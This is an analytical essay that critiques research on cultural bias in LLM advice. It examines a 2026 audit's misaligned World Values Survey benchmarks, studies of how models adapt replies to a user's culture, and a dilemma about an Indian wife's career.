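In April 2026, an independent researcher published an audit of advice on personal problems. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, wrote ten dilemmas that each end with "What should I do?" One user wants to leave the degree course that his parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. Another has a career opportunity abroad but is the eldest child of ageing parents who need help, which is almost the engineer's problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them in four conditions:

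- in English, with no country named (the baseline for the United States);
- in the main language of another country, with no country named;
- in that language, with a sentence such as "I am from India";
- in English, with the same sentence.

The first condition applied only to the United States, and each of the other three applied to nine other countries. This makes 28 combinations of country and condition. With ten dilemmas and three models, the total is 840 replies.

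Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted a benchmark, the average answer to a World Values Survey question in the user's country, converted to a scale from 1 to 5. A positive gap was supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than local values.

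The average gap between the advice and the benchmark was +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria and −0.43 for Japan, the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the benchmark. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had larger gaps than Gemini (+0.46). By topic, the gap was largest for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career (+1.85) and for an arranged marriage (+1.78). It was negative for an employee who thinks a manager's decision is wrong (−0.26). Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models' advice promotes individualism in private life but deference at work, and that it reflects an outdated stereotype of Japan.

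### The survey questions behind the benchmark

These gaps depend on the benchmark, and most of the benchmark appears to come from the wrong survey questions. The table compares the audit's description of each survey item with the question that has the same number in the 2017–2021 World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Dilemmas | Item, as the audit describes it | Actual question |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a degree course; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Q71, authority | Confidence in the government |
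| A wife's career | Q75, gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Q45, divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative's wrongdoing | Q31, obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event | Q6, religion | Importance of religion in one's life |

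Only Q6 matches its description. The survey's data files use the same numbering as the questionnaire. In the American file, for instance, the World Values Survey (2024) labels Q71 as confidence in the government.

The benchmark values suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data and did not just misprint the question numbers. On the item described as divorce, Germany scores 2.35 and India 2.39, which would make Germans slightly less accepting of divorce than Indians. Japan's score on the same item is 5.00, the maximum. That would fit the real Q45, which is about authority, since a World Values Survey summary of the Japanese results notes that respondents dislike "authority". Germany scores below Nigeria on the item described as gender roles, which is hard to believe for gender roles but quite possible for confidence in universities.

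The audit's check on its benchmark could not have caught this error. GPT-4o independently matched the ten dilemmas to the five themes and agreed with Jeripity Venkata on seven. This shows that "gender roles" is a sensible theme for the wife's dilemma, but not that Q75 is about gender roles.

If the values do come from the numbered questions, the audit used opinions on whether men make better executives as a benchmark for advice to an eldest child about leaving ageing parents. Another question in the same questionnaire, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, would have been far more relevant. The result about managers has a similar problem. The models' advice was more deferential than a benchmark based on distrust of the government, but people can distrust their government and still think it rude to contradict a boss.

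The conversion to a five-point scale is also doubtful. Jeripity Venkata explains values of 1.00 and 5.00 as national averages at the ends of the answer scale. Japan's 5.00 on Q45 would then mean that every respondent thought greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. More likely, the calculation set the ends of the scale at the most extreme countries in some group, as Hofstede did with his scores. A benchmark of 1 would then mark the lowest country in that group, while a rating of 1 means "strongly collectivist", so subtracting one from the other would have no clear meaning.

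### The gaps recalculated by country

The next table combines the audit's published ratings and benchmarks. The resulting gaps match those Jeripity Venkata reports to within about 0.02, apart from rounding. The last column gives the average rating when users wrote in English and named their country, except for the United States, where they named no country.

| Country | Average rating | Benchmark | Gap | Rating in English |
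|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 | 3.78 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 | 3.85 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.49 | +1.16 | 3.50 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 | 4.02 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 | 3.05 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 | 4.40 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 | 4.23 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 | 3.77 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 | 3.50 |

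Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger ones than India. The American gap matters more, because by this method the models' advice to Americans was also 0.65 points more individualist than American values. The average gap for the other nine countries was 0.77, only about 0.12 points larger. Most of the headline figure is therefore not evidence of a Western bias against users elsewhere. It could come from the way the judges used their scale or from the dilemmas themselves.

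Mexico's small gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. Mexico has the maximum benchmark of 5.00 on confidence in the government, which counts for three of the ten dilemmas. If Mexicans trusted their government as much as the Chinese trust theirs, Mexico's average benchmark would fall by 1.2 points and its gap would rise from +0.17 to +1.37, even if the advice stayed the same.

### Whether a survey average can be subtracted from a rating of advice

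Better survey questions would not fully solve the problem, because an opinion about society in general differs from advice to a particular person. In one dilemma, the user has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended therapy, but the family thinks therapy would bring shame. The audit compares the AI's advice with how highly people in the user's country rate the importance of religion. A Nigerian who rates religion as very important might still tell a cousin with severe anxiety to see the therapist.

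The dilemmas also give advisers reasons to favour the individual. Jeripity Venkata describes them as symmetric, but the student feels "suffocated every day" and is failing the course, and the wife writes that she does not want to give up her career. Many people who value family duty would hesitate to tell either of them to carry on as before. A fairer benchmark would be advice on the same dilemmas written by Nigerians, Indians and Japanese people and rated by the same judges. Even then, a gap between the AI's advice and theirs would not show that the AI's advice was bad for the person who asked, because whether advice should match local averages is a separate question.

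The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.575, so they share about a third of their variation. The average of the two has a reliability of about 0.73 by Cronbach's alpha, which is good enough for comparing averages over many replies but poor for judging a single one. The correlation also can't reveal an error that both judges share. If both rated every reply half a point too high, the true average gap would be +0.26 instead of +0.76. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may share the individualist bias of the models they rated, and recommends calibrating them against human raters from each country.

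The judges' instructions included the user's country and the reply but not the dilemma, so a judge could have rated the same words differently depending on where the user came from. The audit tested this by accident, because the Nigerian prompts were all in English and the ones that named no country were identical to the American baseline prompts. The average ratings were 4.17 when the judges were told that the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told that the user was American. The country probably had little effect on the ratings, at least for these two countries. The identical prompts also mean that for a third of the "Nigerian" replies, the models had no way of knowing that they were advising a Nigerian.

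### What the ratings show without the benchmark

The replies in English allow a simpler comparison, because the dilemmas stayed the same and only the sentence about where the user came from changed. Ratings ranged from 3.05 for Indians to 4.40 for Germans, so the models did adapt their advice. Every average except India's was at least half a point on the individualist side of the scale's midpoint. These figures don't show what people in each country would want, but they don't depend on the wrong survey questions.

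The models did not simply match their advice to how individualist a country is. They gave Nigerians advice about as individualist as they gave South Koreans, and more individualist than they gave Japanese users. Japan received the same average rating as China and Mexico, almost a point below Germany, even though later national surveys place Japan close to the United States. It is therefore plausible that the models rely on an old stereotype of Japan, though the figure of −0.43 is not good evidence for this. Each of these averages comes from only 30 replies, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be noise.

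The contrast between work and private life also partly remains. Adding the gaps back to the benchmarks gives the judges' average ratings, which were about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for challenging the manager. Advice about the manager was close to balanced. It was not necessarily deferential, because the user had explained that objecting openly could seriously damage their career, and an adviser who cares only about the user's interests might well suggest raising the matter in private. As with the employees in Hofstede's survey, caution about a boss can come from fear of the consequences as easily as from respect for rank.

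The evidence on language is weaker. When users named their country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). Because Jeripity Venkata ran this test on three models, a common correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167, and neither result would pass. The translations came from Google Translate, so an odd phrase in one language could also have changed the advice.

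An earlier study by Julia Kharchenko and colleagues examined the advice models gave across 36 combinations of country and language. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that models could tell opposing values apart but did not apply them consistently in their advice, even when told to answer as someone from a given country. A model's ability to describe a country's values is therefore poor evidence of how it will advise a user from there.

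### Opinions on debate statements

In February 2026, Negru and colleagues studied the opinions that language models express. They took 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They used four models to identify which of Hofstede's dimensions each statement was relevant to, and to score agreement with it from −2 to +2 on those dimensions. Agreeing to ban unpaid internships, for example, counted towards small power distance. They then had the same models argue for and against each statement and state whether they agreed with it. Negru and colleagues concluded that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work.

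Their main comparison, however, used only the statements on which the American and Chinese models gave different answers. Leaving out the statements they agreed on makes any difference look much larger. Suppose the two groups answer 68 statements about power distance, scoring +1 for each answer that favours larger power distance and −1 for each that favours smaller, and disagree on eight. The Chinese models favour larger power distance on five of the eight and the American models on three. On those eight statements, the Chinese average is +0.25 and the American average is −0.25, a difference of 0.5. Over all 68, the averages differ by only 0.06.

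Negru and colleagues also published the averages over all the relevant statements. The table shows them for each model in its developers' main language.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |

On individualism, the two American models average 0.25 and the two Chinese models 0.13, a difference of 3 percent of the four-point scale. On power distance, the averages differ by about 2 percent of the scale. The two American models differ from each other on power distance by 0.42 points, more than five times the difference between the two countries' averages. DeepSeek also scores lower on power distance than GPT-4.1. The small differences between countries are mostly in the same direction as Hofstede's scores, but with only two models per country, they could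 easily reflect the habits of particular companies.

The labels add further uncertainty. When four people checked a sample, their individualism scores differed from one another's by an average of 1.2 points. This is unsurprising, because individualism covers loosely related views. Supporting a right to decide when to die and opposing mandatory organ donation both count as individualist, but neither opinion is much help in predicting whether someone would move away from an ageing grandmother.

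Changing the prompt from English to Chinese made no statistically significant difference to any model's individualism score. This is closer to Sun and Wang's results than to those of Lu's team, although opinions on public policy may depend less on language than answers about family and colleagues do.

### Giving a language a country's score

Hofstede's scores describe countries, which is another problem for studies that use them to compare languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (March 2026), Fukui tested groups of AI agents in 16 languages and measured how fast an index of the mismatch between what agents said and did rose as more of them received safety instructions. This rate had a correlation of 0.474 with power distance, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.064).

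To calculate the correlation, Fukui gave each language the score of one country, such as the United States for English. But many Indians and Nigerians also write online in English. For Spanish, the score depends heavily on which country is chosen, since Guatemala has a power distance of 95 and Costa Rica 35. Fukui names Brazil as the country for Portuguese but lists an individualism score of 27, which is Portugal's original score. With only 16 data points, changing a few of these choices could noticeably strengthen or weaken the correlation.

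### Values in real conversations

All these studies use requests that researchers wrote or selected. Records of real conversations show what people ask, and so which values matter in practice. In 2025, Anthropic analysed 308,000 conversations with Claude. According to Jeripity Venkata, Claude expressed values such as personal autonomy and helping individuals achieve their aims in about 35 percent of exchanges. This fits the audit's finding that all three models' advice stressed autonomy, which DeepSeek-V3 rated at about 4.6 out of 5.

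A percentage like this is hard to interpret as a measure of individualism. Someone who asks for help with a job application has already chosen a personal goal, and a reply that helps them will express "individual enablement" wherever they live. The overall figure also combines users from many countries, so readers cannot tell from it whether an Indian and an American with the same problem receive different advice.

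Breaking the figures down by language or country would help only if the requests were comparable. If people in one country asked mostly about code and those in another mostly about marriage, the values in the replies would differ even if the model treated everyone alike. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only similar requests, such as those from adults deciding whether to move away from their parents. They would still need to separate the model's values from the user's, because a person who writes that she cannot leave her grandmother will probably get a different reply from one who writes that she feels trapped.

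## Adapting AI replies to a user's country

If a chatbot's advice leans towards personal choice whoever is asking, an obvious remedy is to adapt it to the user's country, and some researchers now use Hofstede's scores to do this. There is much better evidence for adapting how a reply sounds than for adapting what it recommends.

### From country scores to instructions

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, treat Hofstede's scores as "soft style indicators" and try not to fix a user's cultural identity. Their system, DyCAC, runs on top of an existing language model and has five steps:

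1. The model notes facts, apparent emotions and signs of communication style in the user's messages.
2. It picks several countries whose people might plausibly talk this way.
3. For each country, it estimates how likely the user is to come from there and how natural the latest message would be for someone who does. The system multiplies the two estimates and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives each country a weight.
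4. The system averages the countries' Hofstede scores using these weights, then blends the result with the model's direct estimate of the user's style on the same six scales.
5. It turns each blended score into a written instruction for the reply.

On each dimension, the blended score is

$$c = (1-\lambda)\sum_i q_i h_i + \lambda s$$

where $q_i$ is a country's weight, $h_i$ is its score, *s* is the direct estimate and λ is how much the direct estimate counts. The table paraphrases the instructions for two of the six dimensions.

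| Blended score | Power distance | Individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35 | Talk as an equal, plainly and directly | Present choices in terms of harmony and shared results |
| 35–65 | Be polite but not stiff | Weigh personal benefit against the effect on relationships |
| Above 65 | Respect rank, save face and suggest instead of commanding | Present choices in terms of personal freedom and benefit |

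Suppose a user's messages produce a weight of 0.7 for India and 0.3 for the United States. With the original scores, the weighted average for individualism is 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 91 = 61, which is in the middle band. If the direct estimate is 80 and λ is 0.5, the blended score is about 70, so the model will stress personal freedom. Replacing the original American score of 91 with the revised 60 moves the United States from the top band to the middle one.

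It is doubtful whether the system needs countries at all. It infers a country from how someone writes, then uses that country's scores to decide how to reply. A Guatemalan who writes bluntly about her ambitions may get a large weight for the United States, and with it the American scores for uncertainty avoidance and indulgence, even though her message had nothing to do with either. Qualities that are correlated across countries need not occur together in one person. The country with the largest weight also changed more than twice in 70 percent of the test conversations. Hofstede thought people acquire their values in childhood, so whatever changes this quickly is probably closer to mood or tactics than to values.

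Dai and colleagues tested the system on 450 role-played conversations between AI agents, with GPT-4o as the judge. The system raised a small Qwen model's average across seven ratings from 3.56 to 3.80. Removing the cultural component lowered the average to 3.61, but removing the system's memory lowered it almost as much, to 3.65. In another test, models had to name the emotion that a story would evoke in speakers of a given language. On the text-only version, the system raised a Gemma model's score from 31.4 to 41.9, while a rival method in which two AI agents debated the answer reached 41.4. Neither test included users' own judgments of the replies. A stronger test would shuffle Hofstede's scores among the countries. If the replies were just as good afterwards, the scores would not be helping.

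*HiCAP* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts replies to personality as well as culture. It sets a baseline for tone and politeness using a cultural category rather than Hofstede's scores, then adjusts the wording to whether the user is high or low on five personality traits, such as extraversion. Training penalises adjustments that stray too far from the baseline on average. Treating personality as a correction to a cultural baseline may suit manners, but personality varies far more within countries than between them.

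### Politeness in translated e-mails

Manners are a good thing to adapt to a user's country because people from the same country are more likely to share manners than values. Nearly everyone in a Japanese office, for example, knows how to address a supervisor, whatever they think of him.

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) used GPT-4.5 to translate five e-mails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese. In the e-mails, the employee asked for a deadline extension, declined an after-hours event, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for wrong data and gave thanks. They translated each e-mail with three different prompts. The shortest contained only a request for a translation. Another specified a Japanese supervisor as the reader and a polite tone that would sound natural. The longest added rules about titles, opening phrases and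 honorifics, and described Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist".

Fifty native Japanese speakers rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | How appropriate the e-mail was | Willingness to do what it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Japanese supervisor named | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette rules added | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts made the e-mails significantly more appropriate than plain translation did, but only the longest significantly increased willingness to comply. The two longer prompts did not differ significantly on either measure, so the study gives little reason to think that telling the model about power distance and collectivism helped. Japan's original power distance score is slightly below average, and the rules about titles and honorifics could easily account for the last 0.11 points.

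The translations support this reading. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4.5 kept first names and added a polite suffix. It switched to family names when the prompt identified the reader, and to job titles when the prompt included the rules. The e-mails hardly became less direct, even though the longest prompt described Japanese business communication as often indirect. This evidence comes from five e-mails and one model, and the raters only reported what they would do.

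Even a translator can change the substance of a message while adjusting its tone. In the e-mail about the deadline, the American employee asked for two more days because a colleague's dashboard was out of date. The translation made with etiquette rules added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may read this as ordinary modesty, but an employee who doesn't know Japanese wouldn't know that the e-mail now admitted a fault.

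One way to tell whether an adaptation changes the substance of advice or only its form is to check whether the options, reasons or recommendation have changed. DyCAC's instructions on power distance mostly concern form. Its instructions on individualism also affect substance, because presenting a choice in terms of shared results changes which reasons the user considers. Mistakes about substance are more serious, since a reply that talks someone out of her job costs her a salary, whereas an overly formal reply is only awkward.

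### Country and other traits in Europe

Adapting the substance by country makes more sense if country largely determines how well a model's answers fit a person. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this with the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023–2024. They put the survey's questions about values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. For each question, a model's fit with a person was

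$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where each *a* is an answer and *R* is the number of answer options. Wightman and colleagues averaged this over the questions that all ten models had answered. They then calculated how much of the variation in fit they could predict from a person's country, from 15 other traits such as education, income and religion, and from both together.

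Country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in fit, depending on the model. For every model, it explained about as much as the 15 traits combined, or more. Country and traits together explained 28 to 43 percent, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model. The country differences hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of people. Country therefore matters, and not just because some countries have more graduates or churchgoers.

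These percentages are higher than the 2–12 percent of variation in values that earlier research attributed to country. Averaging over dozens of questions probably removes much of the noise in individual answers, and the survey also asked about contested subjects such as gay rights, climate change and the European Union. On 21 questions about personal values alone, country explained much less for most of the models. So knowing that someone is Bulgarian may help more to predict her opinion on adoption by gay couples than to predict how much she values independence.

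The models fitted Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a point per question on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between people who live comfortably on their income and those who struggle most. The fit was also below average for people with a non-Western migration background and for those who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority. Moving a model closer to a country's average would not necessarily help these groups. Wightman and colleagues warn that a majority profile disregards minority views.

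### Closer to the average, with less variety

Training a model to match survey answers can make this problem worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They had the models answer 31 questions as particular people, such as a female teacher of a certain age and class in China, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. They scored each model out of 100 on *alignment*, which is how closely its answers match those of the person it is imitating, and on *diversity*, which is how much its answers differ between people from different countries.

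Training raised alignment by 2 to 12 points but lowered diversity from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model. Diversity among the real respondents was 37.9. In one version of Google's Gemma 2, alignment rose by about 2 points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5. After training, that model gave almost the same answers whether it was imitating a Nigerian or an American, which defeats the purpose of cultural training.

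A model can score better by ignoring differences between people in the same country. Suppose 60 percent of them choose one of two answers and 40 percent choose the other, and the model cannot predict who will choose which. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it will match a random person 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. If it always gives the majority's answer, it will match 60 percent of the time, but it will never give the answer that the other 40 percent chose.

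However, the trained models did not always settle on the majority's answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of training, on models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may lose less. Their results still show why developers should not judge cultural adaptation only by closeness to survey answers.

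### A woman in India asks whether to keep her job

One of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas comes from a woman who married six months ago, after spending several years building a career. Her husband expects her to leave her job and look after the household, and both families support him. She does not want to give up her career and asks what to do. In one version she adds, "I am from India."

Users who said they were from India got much less individualist advice than users who named no country. The audit's ratings do not distinguish how the advice was worded from what it recommended, so the models may have become more tactful about in-laws or more willing to recommend giving way.

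People who favour following local averages can point out that she will live with the outcome among her own relatives. She may lose their help with money or children if she follows advice that treats both families as obstacles, and a company in California has no mandate to change how Indian couples divide their work. The average is also a reasonable first guess if a system has no information about her except her country.

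But she has told the model more than that. An Indian average includes the opinions of husbands and mothers-in-law, so a system that follows it may side with her husband because more people agree with him. It would do the same to every other woman who disagrees with the majority, so the errors would not even out across users. The average helps predict what her in-laws will say, but that is different from deciding whether they are right.

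A system that tries to follow a country's average may also follow a stereotype. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) gives examples of language models' financial advice to Indian men and women. In one pair, the model suggests part-time or freelance work to both, but specifies work that can be done from home only for the woman. In another, it advises the man to look for a job in retail or hospitality and the woman to consider training in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts. These examples do not show how often models give such advice.

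Developers would also have to find the right average. Jeripity Venkata's benchmark for India on this dilemma is 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the appendix, and it seems to rest on the wrong survey question. Naming a country does not reliably move models' answers toward its average. In Luther and Brown's second study, naming the country brought answers 22 percent closer to India's Hofstede scores but moved them 4 percent further from Iran's. If the woman lives in Toronto, a system could use her location, language or birthplace, and each might lead to different advice about the same marriage.

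Under a common standard, she would get the same advice as a woman in Ohio with the same problem. The advice might be that nobody should pressure her into giving up her income, and it would come with accurate information about her rights and the financial risks. A common standard protects people who disagree with their neighbours, and migrants would not have to prove which culture they belong to.

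It is hard to decide who should set the standard. If developers keep their models' present defaults, they will impose a preference for personal choice that came largely from Western text and the developers' own decisions. Looking for a fairer way to reach agreement, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained AI agents to represent eight countries. They had pairs of agents negotiate an "overlapping consensus", in which each side keeps its core principles and compromises on the rest. In ordinary debates between the American and Thai agents, the outcome drifted towards English-speaking values. The negotiation method gave more balanced results, but agents trained on surveys cannot consent on anyone's behalf, and India was not among the eight countries. A standard narrow enough for nearly everyone to accept, such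 as a rule against threats, would leave most of her question unanswered.

The remaining option is to ask her what matters to her. The model would learn more from one honest answer than from her nationality. She has already said that she wants to keep her career, so it would be more useful to ask whether the household needs her salary, what she expects to happen if she refuses, and whether any relative might take her side. Knowledge of India can't settle the matter, but it can help the model choose what to ask, such as whether she lives with her husband's parents.

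Asking her what she wants is not neutral, though, because the question treats the decision as hers alone, which is what she and her family disagree about. Her answers may also reflect the pressure she is under, since a woman who expects to lose the argument may persuade herself that she never cared much about the job. A chatbot can reduce the first problem by asking whose opinions she wants to take into account, and she is free to answer that peace in the family matters more to her than her career. The effect of pressure is harder to address, because the chatbot has only her account of what happens at home. If anything she writes suggests that she is in danger, it should tell her where to find help before asking about her values.
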